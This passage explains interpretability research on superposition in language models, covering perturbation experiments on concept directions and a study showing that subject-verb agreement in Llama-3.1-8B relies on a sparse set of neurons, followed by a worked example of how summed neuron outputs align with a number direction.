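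| Directions chosen for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The result for concepts also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the concept directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The 33 directions they used include "Number", "Tense", "Person" and "Gender", along with concepts such as wealth and several natural and programming languages. But the averages pool all these concepts, so they don't give the value of *p* for grammatical number alone.

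The effect is small, though imperfect estimates of the directions could hide a larger one. In a toy network with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, the true feature directions gave a *p* of 3 to 3.4. Using directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8 reduced *p* to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treat this as evidence that language models compute in superposition, but they also suggest that the plateaus could come from a general robustness to small changes. Another possibility is that the model returns unusual vectors to the region where its normal ones lie. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high *p* that did not otherwise behave like features.

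The example with two thresholds also favors pure directions over mixtures, but it has only two features, at right angles, in two dimensions. A value of *p* above 2 therefore doesn't require more features than dimensions.

The result also doesn't contradict Linsefors. If each neuron represented one feature but had to read it from a residual stream in superposition, its activation function could still remove interference. The experiment changes the residual stream and measures the effect many layers later, so it can't show whether the neurons in between are also in superposition.

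### Number neurons in a crowded stream

The most direct evidence about neurons and grammatical number comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They looked for the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that control subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference. Setting those neurons to their average values instead removed nearly all of it.

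Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when they used the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs instead of the neurons, even though the outputs have fewer coordinates. The neurons' axes are a privileged basis, while the outputs are in the coordinates of the residual stream, where a direction for grammatical number can involve every entry. The same signal can therefore be sparse among the neurons and spread over the whole stream. A rotation alone could produce this difference, so it is not evidence of superposition in the stream.

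A neuron with one clear function may still write along a direction that overlaps slightly with the directions of other features. Its effect on verbs would not reveal the overlap, as in the earlier example of number and chess.

When many neurons write grammatical number together, their combined output can align more closely with the number direction than any single neuron's output does. Suppose each of 200 neurons adds one unit along the number direction and one unit along a random direction at right angles to it. Each neuron's output has a cosine of only 0.71 with the number direction. When the outputs are added, the number components reach 200, while the random components partly cancel and reach only about √200 ≈ 14, so the total has a cosine of 0.998 with the number direction. The random components would cancel less if they shared a direction.

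A model could use interpretable neurons to write number along a fixed direction with little interference from other features, while its residual stream as a whole holds more features than it has dimensions. Researchers could test this with the agreement neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They could sum the directions these neurons write, weighting each by how much the neuron's activation changes between singular and plural subjects, and compare the sum with the directions that the model's other neurons write.
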